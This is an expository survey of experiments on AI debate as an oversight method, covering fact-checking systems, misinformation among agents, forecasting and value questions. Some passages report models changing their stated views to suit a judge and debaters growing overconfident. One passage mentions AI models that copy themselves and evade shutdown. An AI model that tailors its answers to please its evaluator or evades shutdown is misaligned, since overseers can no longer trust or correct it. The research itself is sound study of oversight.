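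## Debate inside systems that search for evidence

Engineers have already run thousands of debates about web evidence with models in every role. Automated fact-checkers take a claim, search for documents about it and return a verdict, and several research groups have added a debate between the search and the verdict. These groups want the whole system to return the best verdict, so they report how often it matches the verdict of a professional fact-checker. That rate is easy to confuse with the advantage that debate gives the side arguing for the truth.

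### Two procedures with one name

Most of these systems work in four steps.

1. A model turns the claim into search queries, and a search tool returns documents.
2. The system hands the documents to two or more agents, usually copies of one language model. They may all get the same documents, or each may get its own.
3. The agents exchange arguments for a few rounds.
4. A judge model, a vote or a fixed rule turns the exchange into a verdict.

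Some systems assign one agent to argue that a claim is true and another to argue that it is false, whatever the documents say. In others, each agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers and may then revise its own. A typical prompt, in *When Debate Helps* (2026), tells each agent to compare the other solutions with its own and "Revise your answer if needed." Elasky and colleagues distinguish debates before a judge from discussions that end in a majority vote, and treat only the debates as a method of oversight.

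Only debates with assigned sides can measure the advantage of arguing for the true answer, because agents that can switch sides have no fixed answer to defend. If they all agree on a false answer, no agent is assigned to object. Groups of agents that can change their answers can still reach better verdicts by pooling documents. They can also help show whether a true document prevails over a false one when different agents have read them.

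### One claim, from search to verdict

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Debating Truth*, built DebateCV, a debate system with assigned sides. They tested it on claims from *AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023), a dataset of 4,568 claims that fact-checking organisations had already examined. One claim, which the fact-checkers judged false, is that New Zealand's Abortion Act does not require medical support for babies born alive after an abortion.

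The system selects passages from about 1,000 online sources collected for the claim and gives the same passages to both debaters and to the judge, which He and colleagues call the moderator. The moderator can ask for more rounds, up to about three, and then chooses between "supported", "refuted", "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence or cherry-picking". In this debate, the affirmative debater argued that the Act creates no duty to provide medical care, and cited the rejection of an amendment that would have added one. The moderator chose "refuted" after the negative debater quoted the Act, which says that staff "have a duty to provide medical care", and explained that the amendment had failed because it was redundant.

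A single GPT-4o had taken the failed amendment as proof that no duty existed and called the claim supported. Three copies voting together made the same mistake, although one had noticed the provision in the Act. The negative debater did better because it had a reason to look for the sentence that counted against the claim. An opponent protects the judge in the same way when the debate is about a story hidden from the judge. Because He and colleagues picked this case to illustrate their method, it doesn't show how often an opponent corrects the verdict.

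Two details make this setup less like the hidden-story debates. Debaters must give the content and web address of each source, but no program checks their quotations, so the moderator has to catch invented ones by rereading the passages. From the second round on, the software also shows the affirmative debater its opponent's argument with the question "Do you agree with this perspective?", so a debater on the false side may concede.

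Chen, Tsai and Peng (2025), in *Exploring Health Misinformation Detection with Multi-Agent Debate*, hold a debate only when the documents disagree enough. Their system collects ten articles, discards the irrelevant ones, and has a model decide whether each remaining article supports the claim (+1) or refutes it (−1). Each article also gets a weight from 0 to 6, one point for each feature of a scientific paper it contains, such as a statement of limitations or a test of statistical significance. The agreement score is

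sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights.

If the score is at least 0.7 in either direction, the system accepts the majority view without a debate. The system is for health claims, but the arithmetic would be the same for the Abortion Act. Suppose there are ten articles of equal weight, and nine report the failed amendment while one quotes the Act. The score is 0.8, and the system returns the wrong verdict without a debate. If two articles quote the Act, the score is 0.6 and a debate begins.

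The system then gives the supporting articles to one agent and the refuting articles to the other, in equal numbers, so a split of eight to two becomes two to two. This helps when the minority is right, as in the Abortion Act case, but does harm when the eight articles are right and independent. If each article is right 80% of the time, as in the earlier example of ten pages, eight against two gives odds of 4,096 to 1 (4⁶), while two against two gives even odds. The judge receives only the agents' statements, so it can't recover the original count.

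### What the assigned sides added

He and colleagues tested DebateCV on 500 AVeriTeC claims with passages chosen by human fact-checkers, with passages from an automatic search, and with no passages. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the fact-checkers'. Llama 3.1 here is a small model with 8 billion parameters.

| System | Passages chosen by people | Passages from search | No passages |
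|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 64.2 | 52.2 | 34.4 |
| Three copies of GPT-4o, voting | 71.2 | 54.4 | 47.6 |
| Two cooperating GPT-4o agents | 75.2 | 57.0 | 40.6 |
| Debate, GPT-4o as moderator | 75.8 | 57.4 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.1 alone, trained on labelled claims | 80.4 | 70.2 | 57.6 |
| Debate, Llama 3.1 moderator trained on labelled claims | 83.4 | 72.0 | 65.0 |

Without training, debate beat a single GPT-4o by 5.2 points when the passages came from a search. But two agents that cooperated did almost as well, trailing the debaters by two or three claims out of 500. Most of the gain seems to come from going over the evidence more than once.

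Training the moderator helped far more. He and colleagues ran debates on 3,068 claims with known verdicts and trained the moderator to reach the right verdict from each transcript. The trained moderator was right 65% of the time with no passages, so a good part of what it learned was not about weighing evidence. It may have learned that most claims fact-checkers choose to examine are false. This training also needs many known answers, and debate is supposed to help where those are scarce.

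The untrained Llama moderator wrongly gave the verdict "conflicting evidence" in 26.2% of the cases where that error was possible, compared with 12.6% for the same model working alone. Arguments from two confident advocates made it more likely to choose this middle verdict. After training, the moderator's error rate was 1.5%.

Search quality mattered much more than debate. The best system lost 11.4 points when it used passages from a search instead of passages chosen by people, and debate recovered at most 1.8. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when a fact-checker had to search the full collection of evidence, and methods that adapted their searches as they went did not recover the loss. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) reports gains of 14 to 22 points from replacing search results with the correct evidence. On a set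 of climate claims, models did worse with search results than with the claim alone.

Chen, Tsai and Peng's results are mixed. They used GPT-4o in every role and reported macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to true and false claims.

| | SciFact | TREC-Health | HealthFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 188 | 113 | 327 |
| Settled without debate | 64.9% | 50.1% | 58.1% |
| Score with no debate stage | 85.5 | 78.3 | 74.3 |
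| Score with debate | 83.1 | 81.4 | 82.4 |
| Best rival system | 87.8 | 80.6 | 81.0 |

Debate helped on the two sets of everyday health questions and hurt on SciFact, a set of claims that experts wrote from research abstracts. Before debate, the system did best on SciFact, so debate could overturn more correct verdicts there. Each figure is the best of three runs. A lead of 0.8 points over the rival system on 113 claims amounts to about one claim.

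### Agents that pool their documents

Tool-MAD (Jeong, Choi and colleagues, 2026) has two agents, one that searches a stored copy of Wikipedia and one that searches the live web. Their prompt gives the goal as "to reach a consensus with an accurate answer". After each round, each agent reads the other's answer and may write a new query. The system accepts a verdict if both agents give it and a model rates their answers as relevant and faithful to the documents. If that has not happened after three rounds, a judge decides.

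On 200 AVeriTeC claims, Tool-MAD with GPT-4o-mini was right 62.0% of the time. MADKE, which searches once before the debate, scored 58.5%, and MAD, which does not search, scored 36.0%. Across four datasets, Tool-MAD averaged 71.0%, MADKE 68.0% and MAD 52.9%. With the margin of error, Tool-MAD's AVeriTeC score ranges from 56% to 69%, so its lead over MADKE could be chance, but its lead over MAD could not.

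Jeong and colleagues also varied the agents' tools. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, accuracy was 40.0% when neither agent could search, 60.5% when both used the same tool and 71.5% when they used different ones. Rewriting queries in response to the other agent added at most 2.5 points on any dataset. The agents apparently gained more from reading different material than from responding to each other.

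*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes MADAM-RAG, a system that gives each document its own agent. Each agent answers the question from its document, and an aggregator model combines the answers and explains its reasons. The agents then read the explanation and may revise their answers, and this repeats for up to three rounds.

Wang and colleagues' main example asks when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, another gives 1956 for a computer scientist of the same name, and a third, which they altered, gives 1998 for the player. A good answer lists 1963 and 1956. A fourth document says that the player won a college championship in 1982, which rules out 1998. But in the worked example in the aggregator's prompt, the agent with that document answers "Unknown" because it contains no birth year,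 which shows that an agent that sees only one document can miss what it proves about another.

On FaithEval, a test with subtly false documents, MADAM-RAG with Llama 3.3 answered 43.1% of questions correctly, compared with 27.3% for the same model reading all the documents at once. Only 5.3 points of that 15.8-point gain came from the extra rounds of discussion, and the rest came from reading the documents separately and combining the answers once.

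Wang and colleagues then built a harder test, RAMDocs, with 500 questions. Each question has one to three correct answers, supported by different numbers of documents, and comes with up to two false documents and two irrelevant ones. A response counts as correct only if it lists every correct answer and no false one. MADAM-RAG scored 34.4%, and the model reading all the documents at once scored 32.6%. Results on two variations, with 200 questions each, show what goes wrong.

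- **Unbalanced evidence.** Every document was accurate, but one correct answer had a single document and the other had one, two or three. As the imbalance grew, the score of the model reading everything at once fell by up to 8%, because it tended to drop the answer with less support. MADAM-RAG lost less.
- **Added misinformation.** Two correct answers had one document each, and Wang and colleagues added one, two or three documents for a false answer. The scores of the model reading everything at once and of a rival method that filters documents both fell by 46%. MADAM-RAG's score fell too, but remained the highest at each level.

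Giving each document its own agent protects a lone document from being outnumbered, whether it is true or false. It doesn't correct for copies, so three copies of a false page get three agents. By the third level of added misinformation, agents with a false document outnumber those with a true one three to two, and the aggregator has to choose the minority's answer to be correct.

### When some of the agents have read something false

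Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, measured how misleading passages affect a group of three agents. They gave a passage to none, one, two or all of the agents and let them discuss questions of fact, common sense or morality. No agent was told to deceive. The agents in a group were all copies of the same model, one of three open models tested. The researchers kept only passages that two of those three models had judged to support a wrong answer.

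Becker and colleagues' most useful contribution is to compare each debate with a vote without discussion in which the same number of agents had read a false passage. A group of three with one misled member will often get the right answer because the other two outvote it. Suppose an agent answers a yes/no question correctly 80% of the time, but only 30% of the time after reading a false passage. If three agents vote without discussion, and one has read the passage, the majority is right 74% of the time. Someone who compared a debate's accuracy only with the misled agent's 30% might credit discussion for an improvement that came from voting.

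With one misled agent, debate was never significantly better than the silent vote. On the moral questions it was worse for all three models, by 7 to 12 points, because the misled agent sometimes persuaded the others. With two or three misled agents, debate usually did better than the vote, by up to 24 points when the debate ended in a vote and up to 29 when the last speaker's answer was final, but it undid only part of the damage. A group whose members had all read the false passage finished 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing.

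False answers spread because the agents holding them disagreed with the others more often, not because their arguments were more persuasive. Agents that had not read the passage adopted the misled agent's answer no more often than any other dissenter's. The others adopted the misled agent's answer in 24% to 62% of cases when that agent spoke last and in 0% to 17% when it spoke first. A judge who hears two sides in a fixed order might also favor the last speaker, so debate experiments should vary who speaks last.

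One result weakly suggests that debate favors true evidence over false. On the common-sense questions, giving a true passage to one agent produced 48% to 81% of the benefit of giving it to all three, while giving a false passage to one agent did 25% to 28% of the damage of giving it to all three. The gap was smaller on factual questions, and one model showed none. But the agents could answer most of the common-sense questions without any passage, so a true passage mostly confirmed answers the others would already have given. The gap might disappear on questions that none of them could answer alone.

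A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points in votes where every agent had read the false passage, and did no measurable harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims just before the vote never helped. These passages are machine-written and concern puzzles and trivia, so the effect sizes may not carry over to web pages. Fact-checkers should probably include the warning anyway, since it is short and did no measurable harm. DebateCV's prompts instead describe the evidence to its debaters and moderator as credible.

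### Why a better verdict is not truth's advantage

Debate is meant for judges who know less than the debaters, but in these fact-checkers the judge is often at least as capable as they are. DebateCV's debaters ran on GPT-4o-mini, while its untrained moderator ran on the stronger GPT-4o and saw all the evidence. Such a judge could reach the right verdict while ignoring both debaters. The health system comes closer to the original design because its judge never sees the articles, but it is the same model as the debaters and knows as much medicine as they do.

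Extra computation also improves verdicts, so a fair test compares debate with a single judge that uses the same amount. *VeRA* (2026) compares debate with a single GPT-5.2 judge at checking answers to mathematics problems. The share of accepted answers that were correct was 55.1% with the single judge and 92.5% with debate, but debate used up to 25 model calls for each answer and the single judge used one.

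DebateCV's two debaters also argue for only two of its four possible verdicts. When the right verdict is "not enough evidence", both debaters are wrong, so truth's advantage is undefined and the formula 2 × accuracy − 1 does not apply. Measuring truth's advantage would require keeping only the claims that are clearly true or false, then comparing how often each side wins the debate with how often the judge picks that side after reading the evidence alone.

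The labels raise a separate problem, because a fact-checker's verdict is itself a judgement about evidence. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026), which describes a related competition, warns that its labels depend on the evidence annotators found and reflect the views of journalists and annotators. Labels also go out of date. One of Tool-MAD's test claims concerned the police chief of Fort Myers, and the web agent found that the chief had recently died, but the label was still "supported".

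A more serious problem is that the search results may contain the answer. The claims in these tests come from fact-checkers, who publish their verdicts online, so a search for a claim can return the article that supplied its label. A debater arguing for the correct verdict can then quote it. Glockner, Hou and Gurevych drew attention to this leakage in *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022). Removing the article that supplied the label isn't enough, because other organisations check the same claim and news sites repeat the verdicts, as Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and colleagues explain in *Credible, Unreliable or Leaked?* (2024).

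Chrysidis and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise text from fact-checks. It flagged 14% of the web evidence in one benchmark of image captions and 35% in another. In a third dataset, it flagged 95% of the documents paired with false claims and 6% of the rest, so a model could score well by associating fact-checking articles with false claims. The classifier was right only about 80% of the time on headlines, so the first two figures are rough.

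AVeriTeC's designers tried to prevent leakage, but pages published after a claim can still help a model. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) removed fact-checking sites from AVeriTeC's evidence and dated the other pages where possible. Letting a model read later or undated pages raised its accuracy by 6.3 points, to 84.4%. On claims that also had earlier evidence, the gain was 3.1 points, which they treat as the upper limit on the effect of hindsight. That is still more than the 1.8 points by which DebateCV beat its best rival with the same kind of evidence, though the two tests used different sets of verdicts.

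Models may also remember the answers. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names in claims and showed no evidence, the share of true claims that one model recognised as true fell from 42% to 13%. A model whose training data ended before nearly all the claims were made showed no such fall.

Newer tests such as *VeriTaS* (2026) keep only search results dated before the claim, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) documents that search engines' date filters let some later information through. Jeong and colleagues describe no filter on Tool-MAD's web agent. If the agent did find published verdicts, they did not help it much, since two web agents scored 55.5% on AVeriTeC and two Wikipedia agents scored 56.5%.

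Published fact-checks are good evidence on old claims, and a deployed system should use them. New claims are harder because nobody has checked them yet. Lu and Setiawan found no evidence dated before the claim for 54% of the claims they studied. Some earlier evidence surely existed on pages that lacked a date. But if false claims usually spread before anyone publishes good evidence against them, the debater on the true side will often have nothing to quote.

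## Questions whose answer cannot be looked up

For some questions, nobody could find the answer on the day of the debate, however well they searched. A new rumour is different, because a debater with no source to quote can hope that somebody will check it next week. The idea that the debater arguing for the truth has an advantage assumes that one of the two answers is true, so that advantage has to be defined differently for each kind of question where there is no such answer.

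| Kind of question | Example | What to score a verdict against | What truth's advantage could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Will France win its next match? | The outcome, once it arrives | How much closer debate brings the judge's probability to the right one, over many questions |
| Expert opinion that may change | Does cranberry juice prevent urinary infections? | The answer most experts give on a stated date | How much likelier a debater is to win with the experts' answer |
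| Value or taste | Is live music more enjoyable than recorded music? | Nothing | Strictly, nothing; at most, whether debaters win more often with an answer they hold themselves |

### When the better case loses

Suppose the best possible forecast gives France a 70% chance of winning. One debater argues that France will win, the other that it won't, and a careful judge picks France. The judge still has a 30% chance of being wrong, because the side with the weaker case beforehand may turn out to be right.

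If the best forecast for a set of questions is 70%, accuracy on them can't exceed 70%, so the usual formula limits truth's advantage to 40 points. If the best forecast is 55%, the limit is 10 points. A low advantage may mean that the debaters argued badly, or only that the outcomes were hard to predict.

AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-range predictions) had given that a 2.3% chance and specialists had given it 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. A debater who argued for that date in 2022 would have lost before almost any judge. The judge might have been badly wrong, or might have been right that the outcome was unlikely. The result favours the specialists' forecast over the superforecasters'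 by a likelihood ratio of 8.6 / 2.3, or about 3.7, which is modest evidence.

The judge should therefore give a probability, and experimenters should score it over many questions. The Brier score suits this because it is a "proper" score, which *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) defines as one that a perfect forecaster can expect to do best on. If France's true chance is 70%, a forecast of 70% has an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, a forecast of 60% averages 0.22, and a forecast of 50% averages 0.25. The extra penalty is the square of the gap between the forecast and the true chance, so a debate that moves the judge from 50% to 60% removes three quarters of it.

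### How many questions it takes

The difference between 0.21 and 0.22 is small, and chance easily hides it. When the event happens, the 60% forecast scores 0.07 worse than the 70% forecast. When it doesn't, the 60% forecast scores 0.13 better. Over many questions with a true chance of 70%, the difference averages 0.01 in favor of the 70% forecast, with a standard deviation of 0.092. The standard error after *n* questions is 0.092 / √*n*, so it takes about 340 questions to reduce it to 0.005, half the average difference.

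After 100 questions, there is a one in six chance that the 60% forecaster is level with the better one or ahead. After 340, the better forecaster's measured lead will still fall short of two standard errors about half of the time. A four in five chance of reaching two standard errors requires about 680 questions.

As a general rule, it takes 16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² questions to tell the right forecast from the wrong one, where *p* is the true chance and *d* is the gap between the two forecasts. A gap of 20 points takes 84 questions, and a gap of 5 points takes over 1,300. Most effects in earlier debate experiments were this size or smaller, so a forecasting debate needs many questions to show an effect.

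The questions also have to be independent. In the 2022 tournament, specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress, one of which was QuALITY, the reading test that supplied the stories for the hidden-text debates. Multiplying the four likelihood ratios gives 65 to 1 in the specialists' favour. But all four results have the same cause, AI improving faster than most people expected, so together they are much weaker evidence than that, just as copies of one web page are weaker evidence than independent pages.

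A score also needs a baseline. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) warns that a low Brier score alone doesn't show how much a model has worked out about each question, and compares models with a forecast that ignores the questions' content. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who always gives 10% gets an impressive-looking Brier score of 0.09.

Model judges may need training before their probabilities are worth scoring. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave overconfident probabilities when asked for them directly. They trained it on human judges' verdicts, then calculated its probabilities from how likely it was to name each debater as the winner. The judge became more accurate, and its probabilities no longer clustered near 0 and 1.

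### Models that talk a forecast over

In most experiments with several AI forecasters, the models cooperate. Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, gave groups of three models 202 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Each model forecast alone, then saw all three forecasts with their reasoning and revised its own, and the group's forecast was the median. Some groups combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others used three copies of one of these models. The three members received either the same background information or a different part each.

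The main measure was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the group gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.69.

| Group | Before discussion | After | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models, different information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
| Different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
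| Copies of one model, different information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |
| Copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |

Results were similar when measured with Brier scores. A drop of 0.020 in log loss means that the geometric average of the probabilities a group gave to the actual outcomes rose from about 60.6% to 61.8%. Only one of the four changes is statistically significant, and it would not be if Schneider and Schramm had corrected for running four tests. The experiment also couldn't show whether models gain by pooling what they know, because the background information, which a model had condensed from Metaculus users' comments, didn't improve forecasts even before the discussion.

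Copies of one model can forecast better after discussion if they have read different documents. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave three copies of GPT-5.4-mini 375 questions from Polymarket, a market where people bet on events, with up to 30 documents per question. All three copies saw the most relevant half of the documents, and the system divided the rest among them. The copies made forecasts, read one another's reasons and forecast again. Their Brier score was 0.178, 12% to 18% better than the strongest rival methods, and most of the gain from discussion vanished when all three read the same documents. The documents could date from any time before the question was settled, so some may have been very informative, such as a late news report that only one copy had.

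In Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, three small models from different companies forecast the winners of the 12 groups and 32 knockout matches of the 2026 football World Cup, before each stage was played. They had no documents, only the team names and what they had learned in training, which ended before the draw. They were instructed to seek a consensus over up to ten rounds of chat, and their messages averaged seven words.

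The groups' agreed forecasts beat the average of their members' opening forecasts by about 0.29 standard deviations in Brier score. Averaging four groups' forecasts beat averaging twelve separate forecasts in 31 of the 44 events. The discussing crowd's accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Polymarket's prices, even though traders there knew about injuries and recent results.

That last finding is weaker than it looks. With favourites at around 80%, 44 events are enough to tell two forecasters apart only if their forecasts typically differ by about 24 percentage points. Discussion may also have improved the models' scores only by making them more confident in favourites, which won 35 of the 44 events. In a tournament with many upsets, that extra confidence would worsen their scores. Google's model on its own did better than the discussing crowd, but there was little reason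 to pick it beforehand, since it had been the weakest of the three in two of the paper's other experiments.

Models' forecasts can be combined without any discussion. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of weaker models that would beat the best single model when their forecasts were combined using weights learned from past questions, and found one in 11 of 16 comparisons. The deliberation studies compared discussion with a plain average or median, so a well-weighted combination might match the small gains they report from discussion.

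### What a forecasting debate would need

None of these exchanges had assigned sides and a judge, and Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues acknowledge this about theirs. No published experiment appears to have run a debate with both on forecasting questions and scored the judge's probabilities.

Debaters usually have to defend their side to the end, and the prompts in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study forbade them to concede. A debater whose side has a 5% chance of being right will still make the best case it can, and a judge may take two fluent cases as a sign that the question is open. If the judge's forecast moves from 5% to 30%, the average Brier penalty rises by 0.25², or about 0.06. That is twice what the judge gains by moving from 50% to 60% on a question whose true chance is 70%. On a set of questions with many unlikely outcomes, debate could easily make forecasts worse.

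One remedy would be to start from a reasonable probability, such as a market price, and have one debater argue that it is too high and the other that it is too low, so that each defends a claim that could well be true. The judge would then give a new probability, and the experimenter would compare both probabilities with the outcomes of several hundred questions. The control would again be a judge with the same dated articles but no debaters.

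### People who argued about extinction for four months

The closest human counterpart is the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced the forecast about the mathematics medal. Its 169 participants included superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They forecast privately, then discussed their reasons in teams, with cash prizes for the people whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful.

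Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave the figures in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Superforecasters' estimate of the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and AI specialists' estimate fell from 6% to 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the specialists' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. This was one of the few questions on which the groups converged much, and Karger concluded that "persuasion was largely a wash."

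Even the convergence on AI may not have resulted from argument. Karger points out that the news was changing over the same months. People also dropped out, 51% of the specialists and 19% of the superforecasters according to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A median can move when people leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, attribute the stalemate to incentives. Forecasters who answer a question about next year will soon face an embarrassing or flattering result, but that prospect is distant when the question is about 2100, and people look for evidence that confirms what they already think. Strong believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range. This fits the incentive explanation,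 but it also fits a simpler one, that they expect the danger to come late.

For a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed far more sharply. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Their estimates barely changed, even though, according to Karger, participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments well.

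They also looked for questions, to be settled by 2030, whose answers would bring the groups closer to agreement. The best one was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. Karger used one candidate question to explain why. If an independent evaluator concluded that AI models could copy themselves, gather resources and evade shutdown, the sceptics' estimate would rise from about 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptics gave that conclusion only a 1% chance, and without it their estimate would slip to about 0.09%.

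The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts showed. When asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the concerned group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%. Much of their disagreement was about timing, which a debate between "yes by 2100" and "no by 2100" would hide.

### Answers that experts may revise

On some questions, the best ground truth is what experts currently think. Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 claims were of this kind, but good sources agreed about them so widely that the labels were probably reliable.

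When debates are scored against expert answers that may be wrong, the measured advantage of the truth can overstate the real one. If the experts' answer is correct with probability *r*, and the judge is equally likely to agree with it whether it is right or wrong, the real advantage is the measured one multiplied by 2*r* − 1. For example, if judges side with the experts 80% of the time, the measured advantage is 60 points (80 minus 20). The real advantage is 54 points if *r* is 95%, and 24 if *r* is 70%.

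In a good debate, a debater with better evidence should win against a mistaken consensus, but scoring against that consensus counts the correct result as an error. Experimenters who find that debate adds little on such questions should examine each disagreement with the consensus before concluding that the debaters failed.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues ran a cooperative test with this sort of label. Their models rated 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Human reviewers had chosen half of the papers for oral presentation and rejected the other half. Discussion brought the models' ratings closer to the reviewers' decisions by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The researchers themselves call reviewers' verdicts noisy, so closer agreement with those verdicts doesn't show that the models became better at recognising good research.

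When an answer cannot be looked up, it helps to replace the question with a forecast that can be scored on a set date. For example, "Does cranberry juice prevent infections?" can become "Will the main guidelines recommend cranberry juice in 2030?", although this changes the subject from the juice's effects to the guidelines.

### Questions of value or taste

When no answer exists, an experimenter can't compute judge accuracy, but can still measure whether debaters do better when they argue for what they believe. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tests this. A debater that defends a false answer it believes isn't lying, so the test separates belief from truth.

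Researchers asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, putting each one to each model five times and then again in different words. They kept the 145 questions on which no model changed its answer when the wording changed. The four models then debated one another while a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

Before some debates, a model could choose its side after reading a description of the judge. The researchers had written this description to clash with the model's own view. The models often abandoned their view to suit the judge, but rarely did so without the description. The description was false, since the real judge had instructions to be objective.

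All four models won more often when they argued for their own view. But when a stronger model, GPT-5, compared individual arguments without knowing who had written them, it rated those that went against the writer's view as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues take the win rates as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that GPT-5's ratings may differ because defending a view one doesn't hold takes more elaborate work.

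The judge's own opinions could also explain the first result. When different debaters argued the same question, the judge chose the same answer about 85% of the time. Language models learn from much the same text and share many moral views, so a debater arguing for its own view was often arguing for the judge's view too. To separate the two explanations, one could take questions on which two debaters disagree and compare how often the same answer wins when argued by the model that holds it and by the one that doesn't.

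*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that verdicts depend more on the judge than on the arguments. The study tested five models from 2024 or earlier on about 900 questions that divide people, from moral dilemmas to unsolved problems in science, and allowed them to answer that a question was debatable or a tie. The models often chose that option when answering directly, but much less often when judging two written cases. After most kinds of debate, they also favoured one side more. How often a judge declared a tie hardly depended on which models had debated.

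When a question's answer cannot be looked up, a verdict for one side still looks just like a verdict on a question of fact. Training on it would be dangerous, because the model would learn the judge's tastes as if they were truths. The judge therefore needs to be able to decline to pick a side. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the judge may rule that a challenge succeeds, that the rebuttal succeeds, or that the matter is unresolved. It scores each side from 0 to 1 for logic and for ethics, then adds the two scores with fixed weights.

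The weights can change which argument wins. Suppose a challenge scores 0.9 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and its rebuttal scores 0.6 and 0.8. With equal weights, the rebuttal wins by 0.70 to 0.65. If logic gets 70% of the weight, the challenge wins by 0.75 to 0.66. Whoever chooses the weights can therefore settle the question before the debate begins, though at least the choice is visible.

### Debaters who both expect to win

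When an experimenter has no known answer to check against, the debaters' own confidence may be a poor guide to which side has the better case, because debaters can overestimate their chances of winning. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) reports 60 debates on policy motions between ten models. After each of three speeches, each debater privately stated its chance of winning. Exactly one side wins each debate, so the true chances must average 50% across all debaters. The stated chances averaged 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% at the end.

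In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning. If every debater gives itself an 83.3% chance, the average Brier score is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by all saying 50%. Reading the opponent's case should have made at least one side less confident.

In one control experiment, models debated copies of themselves, and their confidence that they would win still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. In another, Prasad and Nguyen also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, and their confidence rose from 50% to 57.1%. Human college debaters are overconfident too, estimating their chance of winning at about 65% in an earlier study, but their estimates vary much more from one debate to the next.

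Li and colleagues weight each agent's forecast by how extreme it is, so confident agents count for more. If two agents forecast 60% and a third forecasts 95%, their formula gives 92%, while a plain average gives 72%. That is sensible when the third agent has read a decisive document, and it seems to have worked on their questions. But if debaters become surer the longer they talk, the formula would give more weight to those that had become overconfident.

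### What can stand in for an answer

**Consistency checks** can find a judge's errors without a known answer. A judge that gives 70% to "yes" must give 30% to "no", and its probability of rain in City A must equal its probability of rain in both A and B plus its probability of rain in A alone. If a judge gives "yes" 70% when the "yes" debater speaks first and 50% when the "no" debater does, at least one figure is wrong by 10 points or more, whatever the true answer is. Experimenters can run these checks on thousands of forecasting questions without waiting for the outcomes.

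Consistency checks find only errors that make a judge's answers contradict each other. A judge that gives 50% to every yes/no question passes the first test perfectly despite learning nothing from the debates. A judge that gives 20% to an event whose true chance is 70%, and 80% to its opposite, also passes. For value questions, consistency may be the best test available, and it is demanding, since more than half of Carro and colleagues' original 300 questions failed it.

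**Predictions of other forecasters' answers** can be scored as soon as the others have answered. The tournament paid bonuses for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts, since this might be an early sign of who would be reliable about the distant future. The people who did best at this gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe from every source. According to Karger and colleagues, strong believers in AI risk overestimated how worried others were about AI in the long run.

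Knowing what people think is useful evidence of being well informed, but it doesn't show that someone knows what will happen. A participant who predicted in 2022 that superforecasters would put the mathematics medal at about 2% would have earned a near-perfect score, even though the medal was later won. A debate judge trained on such scores would learn to predict the crowd's forecasts, including its mistakes. The method also needs forecasters who answer independently, and models trained on the same text are a poor source of independent answers.

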